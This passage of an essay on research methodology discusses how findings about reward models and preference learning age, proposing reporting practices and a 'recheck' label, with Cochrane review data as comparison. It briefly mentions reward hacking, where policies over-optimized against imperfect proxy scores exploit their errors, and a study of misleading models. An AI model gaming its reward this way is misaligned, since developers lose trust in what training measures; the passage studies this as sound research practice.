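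| Cost | Labels for an Atari game cost about as much as the computing | Fast | New prices, or work that takes longer to judge |
| Threshold | Reward models learn little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons | Fast | A better starting model |
| Direction | Larger reward models predict choices better | Slow | Sizes or tasks outside the tested range |
| Mechanism | Choosing outputs by an imperfect score also selects for its errors | Slow | A reward with different kinds of errors |
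| Proof | Almost no proxy is unhackable once policies can choose at random | Very slow | A setting where the assumptions don't hold |

Scores and thresholds depend on many details of an experiment, and changing any of those details can change the number without reversing the direction of the effect. Findings about direction are therefore more likely to last, but they still need strong evidence. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies overoptimized no sooner than smaller ones, but they compared only two sizes, and within four years a study of four sizes cast doubt on the finding.

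A correct proof can become irrelevant. For example, the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of human comparisons doesn't apply to training on unit tests.

Claims can also turn out to be wrong when the technology hasn't changed. In 2026, for example, critics traced part of a 2024 result on misleading models to code that truncated the stories. A paper's age doesn't make this kind of error more likely. If anything, an older result is more reliable in this respect, because skeptics have had more chances to check it.

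### Reporting practices that nobody has tested

Iacono suggests six practices for researchers:

1. Say what kind of claim the paper makes, and whether it should outlast the model.
2. Record the exact model version, dates, settings, tools and any AI judge.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and which conclusions they might affect.
4. For important claims that are likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to rerun on a successor.
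5. Keep the original analysis, and publish each update as a separate, dated version.
6. Name the event or date that should prompt another look, and put dates and model names in the wording of the claim.

Most of this takes little effort. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and estimate that its three core items would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Researchers often leave out even these basic facts. Of the papers on reasoning models that the team could read in full, only 21% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

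Nobody has yet shown that Iacono's practices improve decisions. Two researchers might put the same claim in different categories. The small rerun in the fourth practice is the most useful idea on the list but also the riskiest, because 20 well-chosen cases might not predict what a full rerun would find. Iacono names both problems as questions for future work. Researchers could test the small rerun fairly easily by checking how often a subset of cases from studies already rerun in full would have given the same answer.

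### A label for one claim

Anyone who cites a claim could attach a short label with the most useful parts of this information. The label needs six fields: what the researchers tested, when they tested it, over what range, who or what judged the results, when someone last rechecked the claim, and what change should trigger the next recheck.

Ahmadzai and colleagues reported that one of the harder parts of their work was deciding what a review's conclusions actually were. The same difficulty comes up with the 2020 result that reward-model accuracy rises with data and size. It is really two claims, and they have aged differently:

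| Field | More comparisons help | Larger reward models help |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | About 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling | About 1.8 points per doubling |
| What was tested | Reward models for short summaries of Reddit posts | The same |
| When | 2020 | 2020 |
| Range | 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons | 160 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Judge | The choices of trained, paid labelers | The same |
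| Last rechecked | 2025, with up to 26 million pairs: holds only if the labels are good and match what the test measures | 2025, mainly from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters: holds, at about 2.2 points per doubling on other tests |
| Recheck if | Labels come from a new source, or cover work too long for a person to read | Developers use much larger reward models, or judges that write out their reasoning |

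Anyone who reads only the original paper would trust both claims equally. The label shows that the claim about size has held up well, but the claim about data now needs a condition. Stiennon and colleagues had no reason to state that condition because they had trained their labelers carefully.

The test measured agreement with labelers, which a reader could easily mistake for the ability to train a better policy. The judge field can't prevent that mistake, but it puts the relevant fact where the reader will see it.

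Some of the triggers have already occurred. AI models now supply many of the labels, agents work for hours on tasks that nobody reviews in full, and some AI judges reason in writing before they choose. Under its label, the 2020 result is due for a recheck in these settings. It is still a reasonable guide for training an ordinary reward model on people's choices between short texts.

A trigger works better here than an expiry date because new models arrive at irregular intervals and most of them don't affect most claims. A date would have prompted needless retests of the claim about size, and might have come too late for the claim about data, which became doubtful as soon as developers started to use millions of unchecked pairs.

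### The risk of discarding sound work

Labels like "recheck due" could do harm, because readers may take them to mean "probably wrong" and ignore a good experiment. Evidence from medical reviews suggests that this would usually be a mistake. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found that conclusions changed in only eight of 204 updated Cochrane reviews. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites similar figures of 3 to 9%. These rates are much lower than the 57% in the study by Shojania and colleagues, partly because a sign that a review needs updating doesn't always lead to a new conclusion, and partly because more than half of the 204 updates added no new trials to the main analysis.

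A strict expiry rule would discard preference-learning results that are still useful. The human ratings of heavily optimized summaries from 2020, for example, are still an important check on later simulations, but such a rule would have discarded the study years ago because its models are tiny by current standards.

Iacono argues that the claim should be refreshed rather than the paper. Readers in 2020 disliked those summaries, and later models don't change that. The general claim that policies get worse when developers optimize them too hard does need rechecking, and the old measurements remain part of the evidence for it. Medical panels already do this when they revise one recommendation in a living guideline and leave the others unchanged.

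This answer addresses the logic of the objection, but readers may still skip anything marked as old. Labeling a result "Last rechecked in 2025, still holds up to 8 billion parameters" instead of "expired" can help, because it gives readers a reason to use the result rather than only a reason to avoid it.

The larger practical problem is finding people to do the rechecking. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that 63% of 8,141 Cochrane reviews of treatments and other interventions were never updated, even though Cochrane exists to produce and maintain such reviews. AI researchers get more credit for a new method than for repeating an old test. Labels should therefore record only completed checks and never promise future ones. Cochrane called some COVID-19 reviews "living" but never updated them. These were more misleading than ordinary dated reviews, because readers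 would assume from the name that someone was still keeping them up to date.
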